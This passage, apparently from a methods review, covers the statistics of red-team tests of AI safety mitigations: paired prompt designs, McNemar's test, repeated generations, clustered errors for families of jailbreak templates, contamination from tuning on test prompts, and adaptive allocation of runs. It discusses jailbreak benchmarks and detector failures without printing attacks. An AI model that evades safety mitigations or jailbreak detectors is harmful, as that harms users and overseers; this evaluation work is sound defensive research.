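In the three-stratum example, the threshold is 0.029 for plain requests, 0.046 for reworded ones and almost zero for multi-turn attacks. Even a weak tendency for the same prompts to succeed against both versions is enough to exceed these thresholds. The next table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.4 in every stratum.

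| Prompts in the two arms | Division among strata | Division between arms | Variance × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Proportional | Equal | 0.2403 |
| Separate | Neyman | Neyman | 0.1654 |
| Same | Proportional | Equal | 0.1501 |
| Same | Neyman | Equal | 0.1067 |

Pairing alone saves more runs than Neyman allocation of both strata and arms, and it requires no knowledge of the variances. In the last row, each stratum gets pairs in proportion to its weight times the standard deviation of D. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, the shares are 41%, 47% and 12%, the same as without pairing. With 1,200 runs the standard error is 0.0094, and the best design with separate prompts would need about 1,860 runs to match it. The paired design beats the efficiency bound of 0.1654/n from the previous section because that bound applies only to experiments that observe one outcome per unit.

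### Why disagreements carry the information

Suppose a team sends 1,000 reworded requests to both arms. With rates of 0.30 and 0.10 and a correlation of 0.4, the expected results are as follows.

| | Harmful with the mitigation | Harmless with the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful without it | 85 | 215 |
| Harmless without it | 15 | 685 |

The estimated effect is (15 − 215)/1,000, or −0.20. The 770 prompts on which the two versions agree each contribute a difference of zero, so they affect the estimate only by counting toward the 1,000 in the denominator. The variance of the per-prompt difference D is the share of prompts on which the versions disagree minus the squared effect, or 0.23 − 0.04 = 0.19. If the two grades were independent, the versions would disagree on 340 prompts instead of 230. The net difference would still be 200, so the variance would rise to 0.34 − 0.04 = 0.30.

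McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired yes/no outcomes, uses only the prompts on which the two versions disagree. If the mitigation had no effect on the rate, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. With b disagreements in one direction and c in the other, the exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of getting min(b, c) or fewer heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, capped at 1. Ten prompts that only the old version fails and two that only the new one fails give p = 0.039, whether the versions agree on 50 other prompts or on 5,000.

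*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard of ordinary benchmark questions. The usual unpaired formula required more prompts than the paired test by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. The savings closely matched the textbook factor 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the correlation between paired results, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.5. Kotawala also warns against multiplying the sample size per arm from an unpaired calculator by 1 − φ. With several common calculators, this gives about half the number needed. For example, with rates of 0.65 and 0.60 and a correlation of 0.30, it gives 515 prompts instead of 1,028.

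### When pairing gains little

Two yes/no outcomes with different rates cannot be perfectly correlated. When the mitigation lowers the rate from p₀ to p₁, the formula in Kotawala's paper puts the highest possible correlation at

φ_max = √[ p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁)) ].

For reworded requests the highest possible correlation is 0.51, so the assumed 0.4 is fairly close to the limit. As the mitigation improves, the limit drops and the correlation needed for pairing to be the better choice rises. If the mitigation cut the rate on reworded requests by nine tenths, from 0.30 to 0.03, pairing would need a correlation of at least 0.265, and the limit would be 0.269. With a still more effective mitigation, a team that knew the variances would do better to use separate prompts and give most of the runs to the unmitigated arm.

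Pairing increases variance when the correlation is negative. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) makes this point about simulations that share random seeds. In a red-team test, this could happen if a mitigation blocked attacks that used to work but opened the system to others that used to fail. The table of disagreements would show this pattern, which would be worth knowing about in its own right.

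Output filters, a common kind of mitigation, allow a much stronger form of pairing. A filter acts on a finished response, so the team can generate the response once and grade it with and without the filter. If the filter only removes responses, it cannot turn a harmless one into a harmful one, and the correlation reaches its maximum. In the reworded stratum, the variance of D falls from 0.19 to 0.16. Each pair also needs only one generation, which roughly halves the resources it takes if generating text uses most of them. The method doesn't work for a system prompt or a round of safety training, because these change the response itself.

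### Repeated generations

Let pᵢ be the probability that prompt i produces a harmful response in a given arm. In a stratum with a harmful-output rate of 0.5, every prompt could have pᵢ = 0.5, or half the prompts could have pᵢ = 1 and the other half pᵢ = 0. The variance of a single grade is 0.25 in both cases. Running the same prompt a second time is as informative as running a new one in the first case, but adds no information in the second.

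Miller separates these sources of variance with the law of total variance, which here gives

p(1 − p) = B + W,

where B is the variance of pᵢ between prompts and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance between generations from the same prompt. The intraclass correlation r = B/(B + W) is the share of the variance that lies between prompts. If a team sends each of N prompts to one arm m times, the average grade has variance

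(B + W/m)/N = [p(1 − p)/(Nm)] × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The first bracket is the variance of Nm independent runs. The second is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. With 100 prompts, ten runs each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 runs give about as much precision as 182 independent ones. More runs of the same 100 prompts could never give more precision than 200 independent runs.

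The value of r varies widely between tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found values from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on four fifths of the problems. At the median, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found r = 0.258. Even at this moderate value, the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones.

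*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested refusals by sending 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. At the highest randomness setting tested, 12% to 24% of the requests, depending on the model, received differing labels across five generations. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable and recommends more generations per prompt. That advice suits a team that needs to know whether a particular prompt is dangerous. For an average over many prompts, running each prompt once gives an unbiased estimate, and it makes the most precise use of a fixed number of runs when new prompts take no extra resources to obtain. For this reason, *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which describes a fine-tuning method, scores each candidate model on one response per prompt.

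Miller advises against trying to avoid generation noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. Suppose the prompts' probabilities of a harmful response are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and zero temperature turns every probability above one half into 1 and every other into 0. W falls to zero, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more repeats cannot reduce B. Users may also run the system at a different temperature, and if so, the test would estimate the wrong rate.

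### How many repeats to buy

Repeats become worthwhile when new prompts are expensive. Let a new prompt cost c_p and a run cost c_r. With N prompts and m runs each in a single arm, the budget is N(c_p + mc_r). For any fixed budget, the variance is proportional to

(B + W/m)(c_p + mc_r) = Bc_p + Wc_r + mBc_r + Wc_p/m.

Only the last two terms depend on m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the formula that Zhou and colleagues use:

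m* = √[ Wc_p / (Bc_r) ] = √[ ((1 − r)/r) × (c_p/c_r) ].

If r = 0.5 and writing a new prompt costs as much as nine runs, three runs per prompt is best. For the same money, the variance would be 5% higher with five runs per prompt, 25% higher with one and 31% higher with ten. When prompts cost nothing, the formula gives a value below one, so the team should run each prompt once. Zhou and colleagues still recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, because one run per problem is not enough to separate B from W.

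In a paired design, the team should apply the same decomposition to the differences. Let B_D be the variance of the mitigation's true effect from prompt to prompt, and W_D the sum of the two arms' generation variances. With m runs in each arm, the average difference has variance (B_D + W_D/m)/N. Suppose that r = 0.5 in both arms of the reworded stratum and that the correlation between single grades is 0.4. Then W_D is 0.15 and B_D is 0.04, so the intraclass correlation of the differences is 0.04/0.19, or 0.21. With ten runs per arm, the design effect is 2.9, compared with 5.5 for a single arm. If costs are the same as before and each repeat requires a run in both arms, the best number of repeats is about four per arm.

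The decomposition also helps to judge whether a correlation of 0.4 is realistic. The correlation between single grades equals the correlation between the prompts' underlying probabilities in the two arms, multiplied by √(r₁r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the arms' intraclass correlations. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, estimated the first factor for 150 small models, using 20 responses to each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. After correction for sampling noise, the rates at which two models failed to refuse each prompt had a correlation of 0.984 if the models differed only in the random order of their later training examples, and 0.811 if they came from separate pretraining runs on the same data. If both intraclass correlations are 0.5, the single-grade correlations are 0.49 and 0.41. A mitigation changes the system on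 purpose, so it could lower the correlation more than a new random order does.

An analyst who corrects for repeats but ignores the pairing can make the error worse. *Who Gets Named* notes that when every model answers every prompt, grouping by prompt makes comparisons between models more precise, so applying the usual design effect would correct in the wrong direction. Calculating the intraclass correlation on the paired differences fixes this. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does so for an experiment with AI code editing.

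Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) report a real mitigation test with both features in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They gave a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model a round of safety training, then sampled eight responses from each version to the same 200 held-out prompts. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, a change of −5.5 points with a 95% interval from −7.6 to −3.5. They computed the interval by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the estimate on many random resamples of the data. They resampled whole prompts, keeping all the responses to a prompt from every version together. Treating the 1,600 grades per arm as independent would give a standard error of about 1.17 points, while the published interval implies about 1.05. This naive method ignores both repetition, which widened the interval, and pairing, which narrowed it. The two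 errors nearly cancel here, but nobody could have known in advance that they would.

### Near-duplicates and clustered standard errors

Two prompts can differ in wording and still be almost the same test. *Intent Laundering* (2026) measured similarity within AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and found that over 45% were nearly identical to another request in the set at a strict similarity threshold. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large set of school mathematics problems. The problem is mild in *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, which counts 162 effectively distinct queries among its 200. Intervals that treat all 200 as independent are therefore too narrow by a factor of only 1.11.

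The design effect applies to families of paraphrases as it does to repeated generations, and large families can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when their prompts are only weakly correlated. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that families of 25 prompts with an intraclass correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, which leaves an effective sample size of 29% of the nominal one.

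Real families differ in size and similarity, so analysts usually estimate the standard error from the data without assuming a single r. Miller's 2024 paper brought clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, to language-model evaluation. For N prompts with paired differences dᵢ and average d̄, the formula is

SE = (1/N) √[ Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄) )² ],

where c runs over the clusters. Deviations within a cluster add up before squaring, so prompts that err in the same direction count for more. Take four deviations of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If each prompt is its own cluster, the squares sum to 4. If the two positive deviations form one cluster and the two negative ones another, the sum is 8, and the estimated variance doubles. On real benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors between 1.1 and 3.05 times the naive ones.

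In a stratified test, the team can apply the formula within each stratum and combine the squared standard errors using squared target weights. This works only if no cluster spans two strata, but an attack template can easily appear in more than one. Clusters can also overlap, as they do in the human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench, another common test set. Chang and colleagues used 1,212 of these jailbreaks, each of which wraps one of 300 harmful requests in one of 91 templates. Two prompts can share a template or a request, so grouping by either one alone misses some of the dependence between prompts.

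*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the method to more than two versions. It uses a mixed model, a regression with one random term for each cluster and another for each question within it. Both terms are necessary. On 1,497 shared questions, leaving out the question term raised the standard error of a comparison from 0.0130 to 0.0157, because the model then did not account for the pairing. Software has made the simpler calculations routine. The free Python library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) performs McNemar's test and bootstraps whole clusters from a table of individual grades.

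None of these methods works well with few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors are too small on average in that case, and that evaluation sets often draw on only two to ten sources. If a red team generates 1,000 prompts from five attack templates, it has good evidence about those five templates but very little about templates in general.

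### When an allocation rule counts repeats as new evidence

An adaptive rule allocates runs based on the grades so far, so any error in how it counts them affects the allocation. Suppose one arm has a budget of 1,000 runs and two strata with equal weights, rates of 0.5 and r = 0.5. Every run in stratum A uses a new prompt, while the attack tool sends each prompt in stratum B ten times. A rule that treats all grades as independent calculates equal standard deviations and gives each stratum 500 runs.

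The true variance in stratum B is 5.5 times what the rule calculates for the same number of runs. If the tool has to keep sending prompts in tens, runs should be proportional to the weight times the standard deviation times the square root of the design effect, which gives 299 runs to A and 701 to B. The equal split has 16% more variance than this allocation. The reported precision is much further off, because the rule calculates a standard error of 0.016 when the true one is 0.029. A rule that stops sampling once the calculated standard error is small enough would stop far too early.

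Repeats can also distort the estimated standard deviation that the rule uses. Suppose a pilot puts 30 runs into a stratum where 30% of the prompts always produce a harmful response and the rest never do. With 30 different prompts, the chance of seeing no harmful response is about 2 in 100,000. With three prompts sent ten times each, it is 34%. If no harmful response appears, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and a rule that used this estimate without adjustment would send no more runs to the stratum, even though its harmful-output rate is 0.3.

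Both errors disappear if the rule treats the prompt, or the family of near-duplicates, as its unit. It should average each unit's repeated grades, calculate the standard deviation of these averages (or of their paired differences) within each stratum, and use the results to allocate units among the strata. Once a stratum runs out of new prompts, further runs reduce only the W/m part of its variance, so the rule must not treat them as equivalent to new prompts.

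### Prompts the developers have already used

Developers often build a mitigation from the red team's earlier findings, by training the model to refuse the prompts that succeeded or adjusting a filter until it catches them. If the same prompts appear in the test, the mitigated system may do better on them than on similar prompts the developers didn't use. The unmitigated system gains no such advantage, so the comparison would overstate the mitigation's effect.

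Let f be the share of test prompts that the developers used, τ_used the mitigation's effect on those prompts and τ_new its effect on unused ones. The test estimates fτ_used + (1 − f)τ_new, which differs from the effect on new prompts by

f(τ_used − τ_new).

The number of runs doesn't appear in this expression. Suppose that half the reworded requests in the test come from the tuning set, and that the mitigated system's rate on those is 0.02 instead of 0.10. The estimated effect in this stratum then changes from −0.20 to −0.24, and the estimated average effect changes from −0.062 to −0.072. With the best paired design, a nominal 95% confidence interval would contain the true value about 81% of the time with 1,200 runs and about 8% of the time with 12,000. Coverage falls because the additional runs narrow the interval around a biased estimate.

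A related bias arises even if nobody trains on the prompts. Suppose a team collects the reworded requests that succeeded once against the unmitigated system, and later tries them on the new version. Some of them succeeded by luck. The chance that such a prompt succeeds again against the *unchanged* system is p + r(1 − p), which is 0.65 for a rate of 0.30 and r = 0.5. A mitigation that did nothing would therefore seem to cut the success rate from 100% to 65%. Chang and colleagues avoided this error by choosing each model's most effective prompts on half of its responses and measuring their success on the other half. For a mitigation test, the team can discard the grades it used for selection and run the prompts afresh in both arms. The comparison is then fair, but it concerns prompts that tend to break the old version. (Attackers who keep reusing their successful prompts raise further problems,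 which a later section covers.)

The amount of overlap depends on the dataset. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared safety training data with common refusal tests and found 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts in both, 185 of them word for word, but only 2 of AdvBench's 520. Evidence on the size of the bias is also mixed. A jailbreak detector in *GuardNet* (2026) had a perfect F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) on a test set that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 unseen prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), detection fell from 91% on public jailbreak prompts to 24% on newly written ones. But the new prompts also hid their intent in plausible professional requests, which probably made them harder for any detector, so the drop cannot be attributed to contamination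 alone. By contrast, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested detectors on 412 prompts chosen for their low overlap with the training data, and scores fell by only 2 to 3 points.

A team cannot correct for a bias of unknown size, so it needs prompts that the developers have not used. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a collection of more than 24,000 prompts per language, with a public practice set and a private official test set. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production filter whose developers draw test prompts from live traffic and keep them separate from the training pipeline. The team should assign each family of near-duplicates entirely to either tuning or testing, because a random split of a set like AdvBench would put paraphrases of the same request on both sides. Once developers have studied the failures on a held-out set and adjusted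 the mitigation, those prompts belong to the tuning set.

### A fixed pool or new prompts

Sometimes a developer wants to draw conclusions only about a particular list of prompts, such as how much the mitigation lowers the success rate of exactly 100 reworded attacks from past incidents. Earlier use of these prompts in tuning doesn't bias the estimate, because they are the whole population of interest. The choice of prompts adds no random error either, because the team tests all of them. The only remaining error is generation noise, which the team can make as small as it wants by repeating each prompt enough times.

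The NIST report's distinction between performance on a benchmark and on all questions of its kind therefore affects how the team should spend its money, as well as how wide the interval is. For a sample of N prompts from a pool of M, with m runs per prompt in each arm, the variance of the average difference is approximately

(1 − N/M)B_D/N + W_D/(Nm).

When the team tests the whole pool, the first term is zero. When the pool represents an unlimited supply of future prompts, M is effectively infinite and the first term remains in full. With 100 reworded prompts, ten runs per arm and the variances used above, the standard errors are as follows.

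| Conclusion or method | Standard error of the effect |
|---|---|
| These 100 prompts only | 0.012 |
| All 2,000 runs treated as independent | 0.017 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.023 |

The naive calculation gives an interval that is too wide for the fixed set of prompts and too narrow for new ones. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in the scores of single models, where the naive interval was about twice the correct width for the fixed set of problems and half the correct width for new ones.

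The average effect τ concerns new prompts, so estimating it requires unused prompts and the larger standard error. Published results often don't include enough information to calculate either standard error. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response worse than a fixed reference. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers can calculate an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of flagged prompts, but not the rate of harmful responses, which is what a user would face.

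## Learning the variances while the test runs

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation of the grades in every stratum, and a team can estimate these only by using some of its runs. Errors in the estimates then distort how the team divides the remaining runs among the strata. The methods in this section differ mainly in how they treat a stratum whose first few runs give almost no information about its standard deviation.

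### The two-stage plug-in rule

The simplest method starts with a pilot, in which the team puts the same small number of runs into each cell (one stratum in one arm). The team estimates each cell's standard deviation as √(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the share of harmful responses in that cell. It then divides the remaining runs among the cells in proportion to the target weight times this estimate. This is a plug-in rule because it treats the estimates as the true values.

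Suppose the pilot in the three-stratum example has ten runs per cell, or 60 of the 1,200 runs. Without the mitigation, plain requests have a harmful-output rate of 0.02, so all ten responses are harmless with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the cell gets none of the remaining 1,140 runs. The smallest nonzero estimate, which results from one harmful response, is 0.30, more than twice the true value of 0.14. Reducing the chance of an all-harmless pilot below 5% would take 149 runs in this cell alone.

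A cell that gets no further runs keeps its estimated rate of zero to the end of the test. This distorts the estimated effect most in cells with a moderate true rate. With the mitigation, reworded requests have a true rate of 0.10, and ten pilot runs show no harm 35% of the time. The mitigation then appears to cut the rate in that stratum from 0.30 to zero, which shifts the estimated average effect by −0.025. A larger budget would not reduce this shift, which is about twice the standard error of the ideal design.

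Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, analysed the plug-in rule for the split between two arms. Earlier theory let the pilot grow along with the main test, so that errors in the estimated variances eventually vanished. Cai and Rafi kept the pilot at a fixed size while the main test grew. They found that the plug-in split can give a less precise estimate than an equal split when the two arms have similar standard deviations. For normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, the plug-in split is worse whenever the ratio of the standard deviations lies between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.23. For a strongly skewed distribution, the range is 0.49 to 2.22 with a pilot of 20 and 0.64 to 1.61 with a pilot of 50.

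In the three-stratum example, the ratios are 0.71 for plain requests, 0.65 for reworded ones and 1.02 for multi-turn attacks. With a pilot of 20 runs per stratum, the plug-in split would be worse than an equal one in two of the three strata, even if the grades were normally distributed. Cai and Rafi show that the range of ratios for which an equal split is better widens with the kurtosis of the outcomes, which measures how much of the variance comes from extreme values. Kurtosis is high when harm is rare. For a yes/no grade with harm rate p, it is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which is 1.8 at a rate of 0.3 but 48 at a rate of 0.02. By a rough calculation, the pilot for plain requests would need several hundred runs before the plug-in split became the better choice.

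At best, the plug-in split halves the variance of an equal split, but Cai and Rafi prove that the possible loss has no upper limit. They conclude that researchers with small pilots should avoid the plug-in rule if they expect similar variances or heavy-tailed outcomes.

Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the same kind of rule. They find that a balanced pilot followed by estimated Neyman shares beats equal shares, even with modest samples, when the variances differ enough and the pilot is informative enough. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that a red team should try to learn only how to divide the runs among strata. It can keep the arms equal or pair them. In the example, optimising the strata saved 29% and optimising the arms only 3%, so a team has little reason to learn the arm split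 from a small pilot.

### Drawing the variances at random

The plug-in rule fails because it cannot distinguish a stratum with no variance from one it has barely sampled. *TS-Neyman* solves this with Thompson sampling, a 1933 method that, before each action, draws a plausible state of the world at random and takes the action that would be best if that state were true. The algorithm estimates one average score over several strata, as follows.

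1. Put at least two runs into every stratum.
2. In each stratum, compute the sample variance s² of the n grades so far. Then draw a plausible variance σ̃² = [ν₀s₀² + (n − 1)s²]/X, where X is a random number from the chi-squared distribution with ν₀ + n − 1 degrees of freedom. Here s₀² is a prior guess at the variance, and ν₀ is the number of observations that the guess is worth.
3. For each stratum, compute the gain from one more run, w²σ̃²/[n(n + 1)], where w is the stratum's weight.
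4. Put the next run into the stratum with the largest gain, breaking ties at random.
5. Grade the response, update s² and n in that stratum, and return to step 2 until the budget is spent.

The gain in step 3 is exactly how much one more run would lower the variance of the estimate if σ̃² were the true variance. Because gains within a stratum shrink with every run, always taking the largest gain would produce the best whole-number division of any budget if the true variances were known. The Huntington–Hill method uses the same arithmetic to divide seats in the US House of Representatives among the states. When runs differ in cost, the team divides each gain by the cost of a run.

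The random draw in step 2 prevents starvation. With ν₀ = 2 and s₀² = 0.25, a stratum whose ten responses were all harmless has a plug-in variance estimate of zero, but a typical draw is about 0.05, and one draw in twenty exceeds about 0.11. After 100 harmless responses, a typical draw is only 0.005. The range of draws for a neglected stratum stays wide while the gains from sampling other strata shrink roughly as 1/n², so the algorithm always returns to the neglected stratum eventually.

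*TS-Neyman* proves that the shares converge to the Neyman shares and that, in large samples, the final estimate is as precise as if the variances had been known from the start. The random draws come from a model that assumes normally distributed outcomes. Yes/no grades violate this assumption, but the proof does not require the model to be correct. It does require independent outcomes, and each grade must arrive before the next run starts.

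### How much the plug-in rules lost

One of the paper's simulations closely resembles a red-team test. Its five strata make up 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% of the population and have error rates of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 35%. Budgets ranged from 100 to 2,000 labels. The next table gives each method's mean squared error as a multiple of that of the ideal allocation, which uses the true variances. The "greedy" rule follows the steps above but uses the sample variance instead of the random draw.

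| Method | Relative error across budgets |
|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 0.99 to 1.14 |
| Equal shares | 1.36 to 1.49 |
| Two-stage plug-in | 3.8 to 38 |
| Greedy plug-in | 4.7 to 79 |

The paper also replayed real data from CivilComments, a collection of online comments. The task was to estimate the error rate of a fixed classifier that had labelled the comments. The strata were fifths of the data, sorted by the classifier's confidence. The error rate was 31% in the least confident fifth and 2% in the most confident. Averages over 500 replays, again relative to the ideal allocation, were as follows.

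| Labels | Equal shares | Two-stage plug-in | Greedy plug-in | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 1.10 | 2.11 | 3.56 | 1.01 |
| 400 | 1.08 | 3.29 | 6.21 | 1.00 |
| 600 | 1.17 | 4.73 | 9.48 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 8.35 | 17.2 | 1.05 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 15.7 | 33.6 | 1.08 |

The 0.90 must be simulation noise or a chance effect of small samples, since no allocation should beat the ideal one by 10%. Posterior sampling reduced the error by 7% to 14% compared with equal shares. With 2,000 labels, it assigned 695 to the least confident fifth, close to the ideal 703, while the greedy rule assigned 1,506.

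The plug-in rules' relative losses grow almost in proportion to the budget, as expected from the starvation argument. The ideal error falls by a factor of about 20 between 100 and 2,000 labels, so the greedy rule's error must have fallen by only about 6%, and nearly all of the additional labels were wasted. Equal shares were never more than 21% worse than the ideal, so a team that switched from equal shares to a plug-in rule would have risked a fifteenfold or thirtyfold error to reduce its error by at most 17%.

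Yes/no outcomes seem to be a large part of the problem. When *TS-Neyman* tested the greedy rule on normally distributed outcomes, a pilot of two observations per stratum gave an error 68% above the ideal, but a pilot of five removed the excess. Continuous outcomes are almost never identical, so their sample variance is almost never zero. A judge that scores harm on a fine scale might therefore make plug-in rules safer, although many responses could still share the lowest score.

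The benefit also does not depend on using a Bayesian method. On the CivilComments data, a gradient method that always gives every stratum some minimum chance of selection stayed within 12% of the ideal. It is a simplified relative of the online methods in *Sigmoid-FTRL* (2025) and similar papers, which allow for arbitrary sequences of outcomes and matter most when attackers adapt. A minimum number of runs per stratum offers similar protection and is easy to explain. *TS-Neyman* also recommends such minimums because a rule that optimises one average may barely test a small group that matters for safety. In the three-stratum example, a minimum of 10% of the runs would leave the ideal allocation unchanged, since its smallest share is 12%.

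### Pooling the pilot counts

Posterior sampling learns about each stratum separately. But if most strata in a pilot produce no harm, a team has reason to think that another stratum with no harmful responses is also quite safe. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) use this kind of information in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* to estimate a model's average score on a fixed list of questions. They ask each question several times, with a budget of b runs per question on average, so each question is its own stratum.

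Their method, Hierarchical Bayesian Neyman, begins with m runs of every question and counts the successes Sᵢ on question i. It assumes that the questions' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with an unknown mean μ and an unknown spread. The spread parameter is the intraclass correlation r from the previous section, the share of the variance that lies between questions. Let κ = (1 − r)/r. For given values of μ and r, the expected variance of one more run on question i is

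vᵢ = (μκ + Sᵢ)((1 − μ)κ + m − Sᵢ) / [(κ + m)(κ + m + 1)].

This has the same effect as adding κ imaginary runs with an average score of μ to the pilot. The method averages vᵢ over all values of μ and r, giving more weight to values that better fit all the pilot counts.

Suppose the pilot has ten runs per question, r is 0.5, and a question has no successes. If the overall mean is 0.1, the formula gives a variance of 0.008. If the overall mean is 0.5, it gives 0.040, because ten failures are then more surprising and more likely to be partly due to chance. A question with five successes has an expected variance of about 0.23 in both cases. The number of runs should be proportional to the square root of vᵢ, so the question with five successes gets about five times as many runs as the one with none if the overall mean is 0.1, and 2.4 times as many if it is 0.5.

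To get whole numbers, Shen and colleagues give every question one new run and then assign the rest one at a time, always to the question with the largest vᵢ/[L(L + 1)], where L is the number of new runs it already has. This ratio is the gain used in TS-Neyman, with an expected variance in place of a random draw. The whole allocation is based on one pilot, so the team can launch the second stage as a single batch. Because waiting for the last pilot grades can leave machines idle, the paper also describes a way to start some second-stage runs early.

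The pilot size depends only on the budget and the number of questions. For 100 questions, the pilot takes 4 of every 8 runs at the smallest budget tested, and 16 of every 64 at the largest. The final score combines the averages from the two stages using weights fixed in advance, which avoids the bias that adaptive sampling can introduce into ordinary averages.

To test the method, Shen and colleagues collected 1,024 responses to each of 1,418 problems from six Qwen models, 8.7 million in all. The problems came from 18 groups covering mathematics, science and coding. Pairing each group with each model gave 107 usable sets of success probabilities. The next table shows the average error relative to giving every problem the same number of runs.

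| Runs per question | Plug-in, tuned | Separate priors, tuned | Posterior sampling, tuned | Pooled | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 88.6% | 87.2% | 40.7% |
| 16 | 92.6% | 81.9% | 82.1% | 80.1% | 39.9% |
| 32 | 91.9% | 74.2% | 74.7% | 73.0% | 39.5% |
| 64 | 91.5% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 39.3% |

The pooled method cut the variance by 12.8% to 33.6%. "Tuned" means the researchers chose a competing method's settings after seeing which worked best on the same data, an advantage the pooled method did not have. The posterior sampling column shows results for a version of TS-Neyman adapted to yes/no outcomes.

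Most of the improvement over the plug-in rule came from using any prior at all, since the version with separate priors for each question was only 0.6 to 2.4 points behind the pooled one. The plug-in rule did not fail badly here because its tuning left it little room to adapt. With 100 questions and 32 runs per question, its best version used 28 of the 32 runs for the pilot.

With 8 runs per question, the pooled method captured about a fifth of the variance reduction possible under the ideal allocation, and with 64 runs slightly more than half. In the simulations of *TS-Neyman*, posterior sampling came within 15% of the ideal because there were only five strata, and each soon had dozens of observations. The pooled method was tested on up to 100 questions, with between 8 and 64 runs each. A red team that wants to learn its allocation during the test should therefore prefer a few large strata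 to many small ones.

The pooled method did not always beat equal runs. On a set of 100 mathematics problems with one of the models, it was 2.4% worse at one budget, although the ideal allocation would have saved 23%. The model almost always passed or almost always failed 96 of the problems (a success probability below 0.2 or above 0.8), and a pilot of six runs could not reliably identify the uncertain ones. The 2.4% loss is still small compared with the losses of the plug-in rules on CivilComments.

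The experiment covers only generation noise on a fixed list of questions, so it applies directly to a team that wants to know how a system behaves on 100 known attacks. A team that wants to estimate a rate for new prompts can treat each stratum as a "question" and use a new prompt for every run, multiplying vᵢ by the squared target weight. Three or five strata would provide much less information about μ and r than the 19 to 100 questions in the experiment, so pooling would probably help less.

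### Strata drawn from predicted risk

A team can predict the variances before it grades anything. Liu and colleagues do this with the small surrogate model that guides their allocation. They group the surrogate's ten answers to each question by meaning and compute the entropy, −Σ q log q, where q is the share of answers in each group. Ten equivalent answers have an entropy of zero, and an even split between two meanings has an entropy of 0.69. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size. The average share of the most common answer then replaces p in the formula √(p(1 − p)).

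With 70 labels, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with simple random sampling. It also worked when both models were commercial. With GPT-5.4 Nano as the surrogate for GPT-5.4 on graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave an estimate as precise as 30 randomly chosen labels would.

The way of cutting the strata mattered little. On a 3,000-question benchmark, the method above had an average error that was 83.7% of the error from random sampling, compared with 84.7% for five equal-sized strata and 86.1% for entropy intervals of equal width. The constant that Liu and colleagues add to each predicted standard deviation also had little effect. Any value between 0.5 and 1 gave an error between 83.7% and 84.0%, while a value of 5, which divides the sample among the strata nearly in proportion to their size, gave 87.6%.

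Liu and colleagues also tried setting each question's probability of selection from the surrogate's uncertainty and weighting each result by the inverse of that probability. This did no better than random sampling on any of the four benchmarks. When the surrogate assigns low uncertainty to a question that is hard for the target model, the question is rarely selected but has a very large weight when it is. Stratified sampling gives every question in a stratum the same chance of selection, so one mistaken prediction cannot dominate the estimate. Individual probabilities would carry the same danger in red teaming, where a prompt that a risk classifier rates as harmless may break the system.

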